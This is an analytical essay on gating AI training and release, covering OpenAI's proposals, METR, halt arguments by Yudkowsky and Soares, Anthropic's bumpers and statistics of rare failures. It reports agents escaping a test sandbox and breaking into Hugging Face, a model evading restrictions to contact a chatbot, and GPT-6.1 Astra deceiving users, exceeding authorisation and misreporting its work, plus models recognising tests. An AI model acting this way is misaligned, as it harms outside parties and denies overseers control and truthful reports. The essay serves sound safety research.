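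OpenAI proposed that several senior managers review the safety case for each training run and that any one of them could veto the run, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers responsible for a run would be judged on its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and block a run if the rate passes a set level. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models by staff or customers.

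The veto improves on the Preparedness Framework, which lets the leadership overrule its advisers. But everyone who holds the veto works for the company that wants to train the model, whereas the reactor hearings that Häfele admired gave opponents a say. A safety case, like those hearings, can cover only the dangers that somebody involved has thought of.

### Where the gate has to stand

In January 2025 most developers' policies centred on tests before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that tests at that point come too late. Unlike most products, a powerful AI model can endanger the public before it is released. Thieves may steal it, employees may secretly misuse it, and the model itself may pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself elsewhere. METR compares AI developers with researchers who study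 dangerous pathogens and must take strong security measures long before anyone uses their results.

Another argument for testing early is that a developer may be unable to undo the training of a model. A company can end the public's misuse of a model by withdrawing it from its servers, and can end misuse by staff by stopping internal use. But if it stops training a model, the trained parameters still exist, and somebody can still steal them. METR therefore considers training much less reversible than either kind of use. Deleting the parameters would not remove copies that a thief had already taken. On this argument, the irreversible step can come before release, so METR recommends that developers secure their models before they build more powerful ones and, at a minimum, test for dangerous abilities before many of their own staff use a model.

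Rick Korzekwa at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023). Korzekwa points out that a faulty brake line endangers the public only when the car is on the road, but an advanced AI system might gain influence outside its test environment by exploiting a technical flaw or manipulating the people who work on it. Korzekwa thought rules like those for ordinary products might still help as part of a wider policy. METR, too, regards testing before release as necessary but not enough.

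The incidents of 2026 support testing models before internal use as well as before release. Many of the publicly known security incidents that summer involved internal OpenAI models that the company never meant to release, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. A safety review only at release would not have covered those models. OpenAI now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before it goes to the public.

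An earlier gate gives testers less to examine. Before a training run begins, the model doesn't exist, so developers can only test its predecessor and forecast the rest. They can get around this by basing the threshold on computing power, which they know in advance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 partly to comply with European law, uses legal thresholds of this kind. But computing power is a poor guide to danger if developers can improve a model without a large new run. OpenAI's proposal for reinforcement learning is a compromise that puts gates inside the training process, so developers can examine a partly trained model before they continue. The model they end up with will still differ from the one they tested, but by less.

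### When the test causes the harm

The case for testing before exposure depends on the tests not causing exposure themselves. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents, models that can act on computers without step-by-step instructions, were working on a cybersecurity test when they left the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face. A later METR investigation found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

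The test was meant to measure whether the models could carry out attacks, so that the company could prevent real ones. Instead, the partial test became a small real-world test on a company that had not agreed to take part. The Australian government and the United Nations discovered that OpenAI's agents had also got into their websites, by similar but less extensive means, Mint reports. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal.

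Tests for dangerous abilities are especially likely to be dangerous themselves. To learn the most a model can do, testers give it tools, a demanding goal and many attempts, and they may switch off safeguards that would make it refuse. A model that is safe for customers to use may be dangerous under those conditions. This creates a regress, because developers need evidence that a test is safe before they can run it to gather evidence about the model.

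Testers can contain a model without first knowing whether it is safe. They only need to show that it cannot reach anything that matters, and they can check this by having models they already understand try to escape. After the July break-in, OpenAI cut frontier training off from the live internet and put several barriers around each model. It now regularly has teams of its strongest models look for gaps in those barriers. It also concluded that it should not rely on containment alone, and extended its monitoring.

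Containment failed again in September, when a model in training got past the new restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot, but this time the monitors caught it within minutes. Hugging Face survived the July break-in and OpenAI could change its methods afterwards, so both failures were recoverable. A test of a model capable of unrecoverable harm would have to be contained the first time, and no developer has yet shown that it can reliably contain a test on the first attempt.

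### A limited trial before approval

The economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, ask what a regulator should do when nobody knows how harmful a new algorithm will be and its developer is more optimistic than everyone else. They propose a two-stage policy. The regulator first either allows immediate release or limits the developer to a trial with a small number of users, often called a sandbox. After seeing the results, it either approves general release or orders the developer to withdraw the algorithm.

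The argument compares what a user gains with the harm that user's adoption does to everyone else. Suppose 1,000 people would each gain 10 units from using the algorithm. Society thinks it equally likely that the algorithm is harmless and that each user causes 40 units of harm across the population. The expected harm is then 20 units per user, so immediate release would produce an expected net loss of 10 units per user. The developer would still release it to everyone, because it collects the price and bears little of the harm.

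A trial can be worthwhile despite its expected loss because it lets people release the algorithm only if it turns out to be harmless. In the model, larger trials are more likely to settle the question, but each extra user raises that chance by less. Suppose a trial of *m* users reveals the truth with probability √(*m*/1,000), and that the trial and the period after it count equally. The best trial then has 62 users and a 25 per cent chance of revealing the truth. Each user gains 10 units but adds 20 units of expected harm, so the trial itself loses about 620 units. General release is worth 10,000 units if the algorithm is harmless, which is an even chance, so the trial's expected benefit is about 1,245 units. Releasing to everyone at once and withdrawing if harm appeared would lose 5,000 units.

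An alternative is to tax the developer after harm occurs, by an amount equal to the harm. This works well if the developer shares society's view of the risk, because it then expects to pay 20 units for every 10 it earns and so runs the right trial. But a developer who puts the chance of harm at only 10 per cent expects to pay 4 units and releases the algorithm to everyone. Limited liability makes the problem worse, since a company will ignore any damages beyond what it can be made to pay.

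Regulators could instead charge the expected harm in advance. Immediate general release would then lose money, but an optimistic developer would still run too large a trial, because it expects good results and profitable sales afterwards. In the example, the developer's choices would be as follows:

| Developer's estimate of the chance of harm | Trial size with a tax of 20 per user | Trial size with a tax of 28 per user | Trial size with a limit of 62 users |
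|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent, the same as society's | 62 | 19 | 62 |
| 10 per cent | 202 | 62 | 62 |

The right flat tax per user is 20 for a cautious developer and 28 for an optimistic one. The regulator cannot tell which it faces, and the optimist has a reason to pose as cautious and pay less. A limit on the number of users avoids this problem, because in the model every developer wants a trial at least as large as the regulator does, so all of them go up to the limit whatever they believe. A tax that confiscated the revenue of any developer that departed from the right numbers of users would also work, but it would in effect be a limit.

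Financial regulators already let firms test products on a small scale. Britain's regulator introduced these trials, known as sandboxes, in 2015, and more than 50 other regulators have followed. Although no rule required a limited trial, Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model only to a restricted group in April 2026 to learn about the risks before wider use.

The policy is a good answer to the weak form of the one-way-bridge dilemma, in which people can withdraw a harmful system. If release is irreversible, the model no longer includes a trial, and the regulator should allow the algorithms whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that harm during the trial grows with the number of users, so an algorithm with no users does no harm, but at Hugging Face the harm came from models that had no outside users.

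The proof also assumes that the algorithm's design is fixed. In the 2024 revision of Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), developers also chose how innovative to make the algorithm, and testing with approval no longer guaranteed the best outcome. The theory therefore supports requiring testing and approval before release, but it leaves open how to control what developers build, which is METR's concern.

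### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model could complete difficult tasks with less human help than earlier ones, but it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI decided to concentrate on making later models safer.

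Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that a model which stops at every difficulty is safe but lazy, and that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness but fallen short on safety. This trade-off suggests that the faults were partly a side effect of making models more persistent, which customers want, so other developers can expect them too.

OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched products. This is evidence that a company will sometimes accept a commercial loss when a model fails. The model failed because of how it tended to behave. The High and Critical levels, which concern what a model can do, did not decide the outcome, and a test of ability alone might have passed it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports Jain as saying that the company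 sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. This makes sense for these two faults, which would have harmed users directly, but the summer's incidents happened inside the company, where a bar for release does not apply.

Several academics welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone debated the halt, since nobody would ask whether a car maker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight, because OpenAI had chosen its own process and had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying fault.

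Korzekwa's other objection to product-safety rules is that developers cannot yet reliably predict from a finished model's behaviour in tests how it will behave in use. In one experiment, the researcher Charles Ofria tried to remove mutations that made simulated organisms reproduce faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and eliminated the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stopped reproducing there, so they passed the test and then multiplied outside it. A language model that can tell when it is being tested could pass in the same way.

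Gates are still useful despite this objection, because a failed test is much more informative than a passed one. OpenAI could trust the finding that GPT-6.1 Astra deceived people in tests, since a model acting to get itself released is unlikely to make itself look worse than it is. If the model had passed, OpenAI would have learned only that it behaved well in those tests. The best reply to Korzekwa is to keep the gate closed unless testers can rule out the danger, as OpenAI did with the first Astra model in August. That makes a false pass less likely, but it also holds back safe models whenever the tests are too weak to clear them.

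Baronchelli also pointed out that groups of AI agents can behave in ways that nobody could predict by testing each agent alone, and that the size of the group can change the outcome. A developer who tests one copy of a model may therefore learn little about how hundreds of copies will behave when they work together, as happened in July.

### Who controls the gate

A company that sets its own tests can also change them. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them, while losing customers to a less careful competitor. Similar pressures affect promises to halt,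 and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

Governments can reduce this pressure by holding every company to the same rule. Guerreiro and colleagues contrast the European Union, whose AI Act bans some high-risk uses and provides for sandboxes, with the United States, which has mostly relied on lawsuits and enforcement after harm occurs. In June 2026 the United States moved some way towards checks before release. An executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, but it disclaimed any licensing requirement.

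In practice the government went further, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare analysis calls the result a de facto licensing system. It has a decision-maker and a penalty, but developers also need to know the threshold and the tests. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Access in the last 30 days would also come too late to prevent theft, misuse by staff or an accident during testing.

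On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed that the industry set common limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and that developers show sufficient safeguards before they build anything beyond each limit. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. To compare models, OpenAI suggested a combination of tests that includes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts what comes next in a text. Perplexity is easy to measure in any language model, but it reflects general ability, not intentions, so a deceptive model and an honest one could have the same score. OpenAI said that it had lost ground to competitors because of its pause in September, and that common standards would let developers be cautious without falling behind. It called on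 the other leading developers to make the same commitment.

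## The case for halting

A scaling gate can be no more reliable than its tests. Advocates of a halt believe that no test now available could show that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, would be safe to build. They want governments to stop work on it until such a test exists.

### The "before and after" argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make this case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and in an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*. "Before" is the time when no AI system could kill everyone or stop people from correcting it, and "after" is the time when at least one could. The argument has five premises:

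1. Developers must align a system, which means making it reliably pursue the goals they intend, before it can overpower people. Afterwards it may resist correction.
2. Developers can safely test only systems that cannot overpower people.
3. A system that could overpower people would have options that weaker systems lack, and probably a different mind. A method that aligned the weaker systems is therefore untested on it.
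4. Nobody understands AI well enough to predict whether the method will still work.
5. If the method fails, everyone dies, so nobody can try again.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that researchers should not push AI as far as it will go, and that governments should not let them.

Their example of a mock dictator explains why a weak system may be a poor guide to a strong one. Suppose you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country, and you first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. Bob may behave well because the townspeople are watching him and can still beat him up or deny him the job. The trial also never gives him an army that he could use to intimidate parliament.

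Researchers might try to improve the trial by tricking a weak AI into thinking it has real power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this would test only systems that could be fooled, and that being told about a weapon differs from building one and understanding it in detail. Researchers might also read the system's internal states and predict what it would do with a real opportunity. That prediction would depend on a theory of how minds change as they become more capable, which nobody could test until a system had such an opportunity.

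The example works best if the AI has aims it would hide while people can still punish it. If it has no such aims, the trial in the town is a fairer test. But Bob could be sincere in the town and still be tempted by an army, so the danger does not depend entirely on deceit.

### Space probes

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare superintelligence to a space probe, which engineers cannot reach to repair after launch. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) describes two probes that NASA lost. One was Mars Observer, which cost $813 million and fell silent after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked through a valve, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had learned from earlier probes, but tests on Earth could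 not exactly reproduce eleven months of slow leakage without gravity.

Engineers could correct mistakes in the Viking 1 lander by sending it new software by radio. In November 1982, after the lander had worked on Mars for six years, they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates and NASA never regained contact. An AI developer could also lose the ability to retrain a system or switch it off because of an error, and the risk is greater if the system itself might interfere.

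Yudkowsky accepts that most space probes succeed. He attributes this to a thorough knowledge of physics and to engineers who attempt only what should work according to their science. He likens AI developers to alchemists, who had many recipes but could not explain them. The comparison with space probes therefore supports a halt only if he is right about how little AI developers understand.

### Which premises carry the weight

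Almost by definition, a safe test uses a system too weak to overpower its testers. This means only that alignment methods are untested on strong systems, and engineers often succeed with untested designs when they have a good theory. To argue that the methods will probably fail, Yudkowsky and Soares need the premise that nobody has such a theory.

The case for halting also depends on failure being fatal. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, explains in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* how people might not get a second chance. A misaligned superintelligence could escape its developers' computers and spread across the internet like a virus, and then nobody could unplug it.

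According to a review in Lawfare, the book's central thesis is unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Supporters of staged deployment put most of their hope in the last question, since people may learn enough on the way if progress is gradual, as OpenAI expects. But advocates of a halt do not have to show that disaster is certain, and how much they do have to show depends on who bears the burden of proof.

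### The burden of proof

The precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy, is a rule for acting under this kind of uncertainty. Governments adopted a weak version of it in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, they would not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Under this version, people who want a restriction must still show that the threat is credible and the measure is worth its cost, but they need not prove that the harm will happen.

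The strong version of the precautionary principle requires those who propose an activity to show that it is safe. A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners took this position in the Wingspread Statement of 1998. Under it, an unresolved dispute among experts is enough to keep a technology on hold.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue for a halt using only the weak version. They write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent, and that the nuclear industry and others take stringent precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Yudkowsky and Soares come closer to the strong version. They imagine aliens who will give humanity great wealth if it can make a delivery between the stars, and destroy it if it fails. Scientists who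 had just discovered Newton's laws would have a great deal of evidence that they were ready. A regulator would have to refuse the delivery because of one small anomaly in the orbit of Mercury, which turned out to be a sign that the laws fail at very high speeds. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a real regulator could make that judgement, which is partly why they prefer a halt to a gate.

Critics usually object that a rule demanding proof of safety would also forbid a halt, because every option carries risks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases it might cure. Advocates of a halt can answer that the two risks differ in kind, because the survivors can end a delay however many people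 die during it, but nobody can reverse an extinction.

### What the proposals would stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers wanted developers to use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory paused. The letter gave no precise test for when training could resume.

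The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 has a narrower target and no end date. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. The institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, says that other AI tools could help people flourish. The signers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Statement had 71,390 signatures by July 2026. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in the institute's own polling, 64 per cent of people agreed with the Statement and 5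 per cent supported the status quo. The Statement doesn't specify who would judge the consensus or which experiments would count as developing superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, supply such details in a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead it, because a halt by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The treaty would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and inspectors would have to approve and monitor any other run above 10²². MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a limit of 10²³ for further training of an existing model. These limits are low, since by 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, beginning with GPT-4. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems for purposes such as medical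 diagnosis. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move the hardware to a monitored site. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with targeted cyber or military attacks on the facilities.

The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise weaken the limits. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could match a run of 10²⁴ operations with one of 10²², which needs no approval. A single invention can cut the computing needed more quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

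Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once there is a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They think this could take decades. Members would review the treaty every three years and could leave on 12 months' notice. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to sign.

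Advocates of a halt think it would be a mistake to wait until the danger is clearer, because nobody can reliably predict when an AI model will become dangerous. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new ones.

None of these proposals avoids an irreversible first trial of superintelligence. Even a consensus that it was safe would depend on theory and partial tests. Before that trial, a halt could give researchers time to develop a theory closer in reliability to the one NASA has for its probes.

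### When a pause is worth most

In his paper, Bostrom asks how long people should wait before launching superintelligence if they care only about those now alive. Suppose people can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because it cures ageing. Launching at once raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent, since 3 per cent of 1,400 years is about 40. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk falls to 33 per cent.

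Safety research makes a limited delay worthwhile. A person with 40 years of life remaining has roughly a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in any year. In the simplest version of the model, people should therefore keep waiting while another year of research would cut the risk of catastrophe by more than about two percentage points. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and halves every year, the best wait is about 2.6 years, by which time the risk is 3.4 per cent. If it falls by only a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months, and people would launch with a risk of almost 19 per cent.

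Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system with general human-level abilities but before they have deployed it widely, because they could then study the real system and use it to help. He calls this a "safety windfall" and expects most of it to come in the first year or so. He advises moving quickly to that point and then pausing, usually for months or a few years. The leading developer could pause alone until its rivals caught up, though Bostrom notes that any lead is now only a few months. A government moratorium or an international ban could last longer, but would also be more likely to become permanent.

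This advice contradicts the MIRI draft, which is meant to stop development before anyone builds a system able to automate AI research. Bostrom's windfall requires that developers can contain such a system while they study it, and that its behaviour in tests is informative. In his model of safety testing, more dangerous systems fail more often. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that a sufficiently dangerous system would know to behave safely during tests and so pass them.

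Bostrom's paper also leaves out future generations. He cites his earlier work, which showed that very long delays could be best if future people count and waiting lowers the risk of extinction. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says the paper mostly favours rushing ahead, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

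### Anthropic's bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) accepts that researchers are unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time, and proposes a way to proceed without that understanding. Developers would train a model and then audit it in many largely independent ways, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training, change the method and try again. Once a model passed, they would release it gradually and keep watching for problems.

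Anthropic's central premise is that some known technique could probably detect in time an early human-level system misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm. To escape notice, the system would have to keep its intentions out of both its written reasoning and its internal activity, and tell real opportunities from many staged ones. Anthropic argues that about half a dozen well-built checks should catch any plausible early system of this kind. It had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. When it found partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheating on coding tasks, it changed the training and partly fixed the problem.

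Anthropic acknowledges that each time developers reject a model and try again, they make it more likely that the model they finally accept has merely evaded the checks. Suppose half of all attempts produce an aligned model, aligned models always pass, and a misaligned one passes 1 time in 100. Then about 1 per cent of the models that pass are misaligned. If only 1 attempt in 100 produces an aligned model, about half of those that pass are misaligned, even though the checks are just as good. Developers would have some warning, because they would need about 50 attempts on average to get a pass, compared with about two in the easier case. Anthropic says that developers who keep failing in the same way should change their plans.

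OpenAI's long-running model gives the approach mixed support. Monitoring during limited use caught the model's misconduct, but tests before internal use had missed it, which suggests that catching misalignment early is harder than Anthropic hoped.

Anthropic limits its claim to early systems at about the level of human experts. It says its assumptions will probably start to fail for systems substantially better than people at reasoning, the kind that worry Yudkowsky and Soares. It hopes that by then AI systems that match human expert researchers will be doing much of the safety work.

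Scher and colleagues call relying on early AI systems to solve alignment an irresponsible gamble. Those systems may be unable to solve it quickly, and stronger ones that could would be more dangerous to build. Developers would also have to align the early systems or get honest work out of them without doing so, and confidence in either would be hard to justify. The loss of Viking 1 illustrates a related danger, that a bad enough error could disable the process meant to correct it.

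### Belrose's feedback argument

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose, then at the AI research group EleutherAI, opposed the pause that campaigners wanted that year. Belrose put the burden of proof on those who want a moratorium, since governments do not pause most new technologies. Belrose also argued that almost nobody gets a complex system right on the first try, so safety researchers need to watch systems misbehave, correct them and look again. A pause would interrupt this process by limiting researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align quite well.

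The evidence came from what Belrose called the last "pause", the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Safety researchers then had no general-purpose AI to study and worked mostly on theory, with results Belrose thought were poor or even misleading. Belrose contrasted this with recent work on large language models, in which OpenAI and Anthropic had used human feedback to turn unruly models into helpful assistants. The comparison is suggestive, but researchers in a pause today would still have powerful models to experiment on.

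Belrose accepted that people might get only one try if AI improved suddenly, but thought a pause would make sudden improvement more likely. The computing power that a given sum buys had been doubling every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could immediately train far more powerful models, without the small steps that let people learn. Belrose also expected a pause to drive research underground and to less careful countries, and thought enforcing a worldwide pause would risk permanent tyranny.

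The MIRI draft would reduce part of this problem. It covers chips and algorithms as well as training, which would slow the build-up of unused computing power. It also keeps existing models available and lets inspectors approve some larger runs for narrow safety purposes. One commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* agreed that stopping and then removing all limits would make a sudden jump more likely, but doubted that safety research needs larger models. A jump could still happen under the draft if governments lifted the restrictions carelessly, and its broad controls give more reason for Belrose's worry about tyranny. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence controlled by a few people would concentrate power far more.

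Later evidence has weakened another of Belrose's arguments. Belrose expected ordinary training to remove any secret plan to harm people, because developers can see and adjust every number inside a neural network, which they cannot do with a brain. By 2025, Anthropic was citing several studies in which standard training methods had produced models that tried to subvert human control.

### Whether failures give warning

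Both replies to those who favor halting depend on people noticing failures while they can still recover. Yudkowsky does not deny that researchers learn from weaker systems. One of his defenders, in the comments on *Irretrievability*, says the question is whether they learn enough.

Another commenter there explains why gradual development might work regardless of when misalignment appears. If it appears early, researchers can study it in systems too weak to do lasting harm, and if it appears late, they can use earlier, well-behaved systems to help with the research. Those who favor halting fear that misalignment could be present early but stay hidden. Developers would then mistake untrustworthy systems for well-behaved ones and ask them to do the safety research.

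Whether misalignment can stay hidden depends partly on which skills develop first. The AI safety researcher Sam Marks argued in a comment that systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers chances to catch them and adjust. The mock dictator is a counterexample only if Bob knows from the start that he should wait, because a less shrewd Bob would give himself away in the town.

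The failures at OpenAI in 2026 fit Marks's expectation, since the long-running model openly described how it had worked around a safeguard. But people can count only the failures they notice. If there were also a well-hidden failure, the record would look the same until the system had a real opportunity, so a run of visible, recoverable failures cannot show that no hidden ones exist.

If failures give warning, developers can wait for a clear sign of danger before they stop, and halting now would delay cures and other benefits for little gain. But if the most serious failure comes without warning, a plan to halt at the first sign of danger would never take effect. Scher and colleagues want to halt before any such sign because they think governments cannot rule out a failure of this kind.

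## Do results from a partial test hold for the full system?

Ruling out a hidden failure depends on how much a partial test reveals about the full system. Testers may run too few trials to see a rare failure, or test on too small a scale for an effect to show. An AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. Testing one copy cannot show what happens when many copies or users interact. Researchers have tried to solve each of these problems, with uneven success.

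### Rare failures and the rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and testers run *n* independent trials. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. That chance is about 5 per cent when *p* is 3/*n*, and lower when *p* is higher. Testers who see no failures can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. By the same rule, operators would need 60,000 reactor-years without a melt to support an estimate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years.

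If developers test a chatbot 10,000 times without a failure, they can be confident that it fails in fewer than 3 of every 10,000 uses. At a billion uses a day, that could mean anywhere from zero to 300,000 failures a day. To be equally confident that it fails less than once a day on average, they would need 3 billion tests without a failure, which equals three days of full-scale use. If one test failed, they would need about 4.7 billion in total.

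The rule holds only if the trials resemble real use, if one trial does not affect another, and if the system stays the same.

### Driverless cars

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred test cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred during testing, the cars would have to cover about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone.

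Waymo has since covered almost that distance by carrying paying passengers. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. The cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in those cities, and 95 per cent fewer that caused a serious injury or a death. That is roughly 180 injury crashes instead of about 1,020, and about 3 serious ones instead of about 58.

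Gaps of that size are far too large to be due to chance. The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even zero deaths would fall just short of the RAND standard. Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries, which gives a firmer result but does not show whether the death rate alone is lower, as RAND's standard requires.

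The comparison also depends on the human crash rates Waymo uses. It took them from police reports in the same cities, adjusted them for the areas where its cars drive most, and raised the injury figures to allow for unreported crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, separately studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than among human drivers overall, but more in Austin. Waymo's own later figures for Austin show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes. The two results cover different years and different kinds of crash, so both may be right, and a lower average crash rate does not guarantee a lower rate in every city.

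Waymo's human-driver benchmark excludes freeways. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Fortune, which reported the order, said Waymo knew of no resulting collisions or injuries and had paused driverless freeway rides across the country. The cars kept running on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week.

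The city miles could not show how the cars would handle a closed freeway, because the rule of three bounds the failure rate only for the conditions the trials sampled. In July, Quartz (2026) had reported a similar caution from analysts, who noted that the cars travelled only on urban roads that were already mapped. The long record also spans many versions of the software, so the current version drove only some of the miles.

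### Forecasting from near misses

A language model's answers are partly random, so a query that the model refused once may still produce dangerous instructions on one attempt in a thousand. Instead of asking only once, testers can repeat the query many times and measure the fraction of answers that are harmful. Jones, Tong and colleagues call this fraction the query's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

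Most of the risk in deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, found that the highest probability in a sample grows in a regular way with the size of the sample. Each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the negative logarithm of that probability by roughly the same factor. Suppose that the most dangerous of 100 queries succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time and the most dangerous of 1,000 succeeds 1 per cent of the time. The negative logarithm then falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third, and testers can continue the pattern:

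| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Negative natural logarithm | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 per cent | 6.9 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 per cent | 4.6 | measured |
| 10,000 | 4.6 per cent | 3.1 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 13 per cent | 2.0 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 26 per cent | 1.4 | forecast |

Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten highest values in the test rather than to two points. They justify this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and they assume it is the Gumbel distribution.

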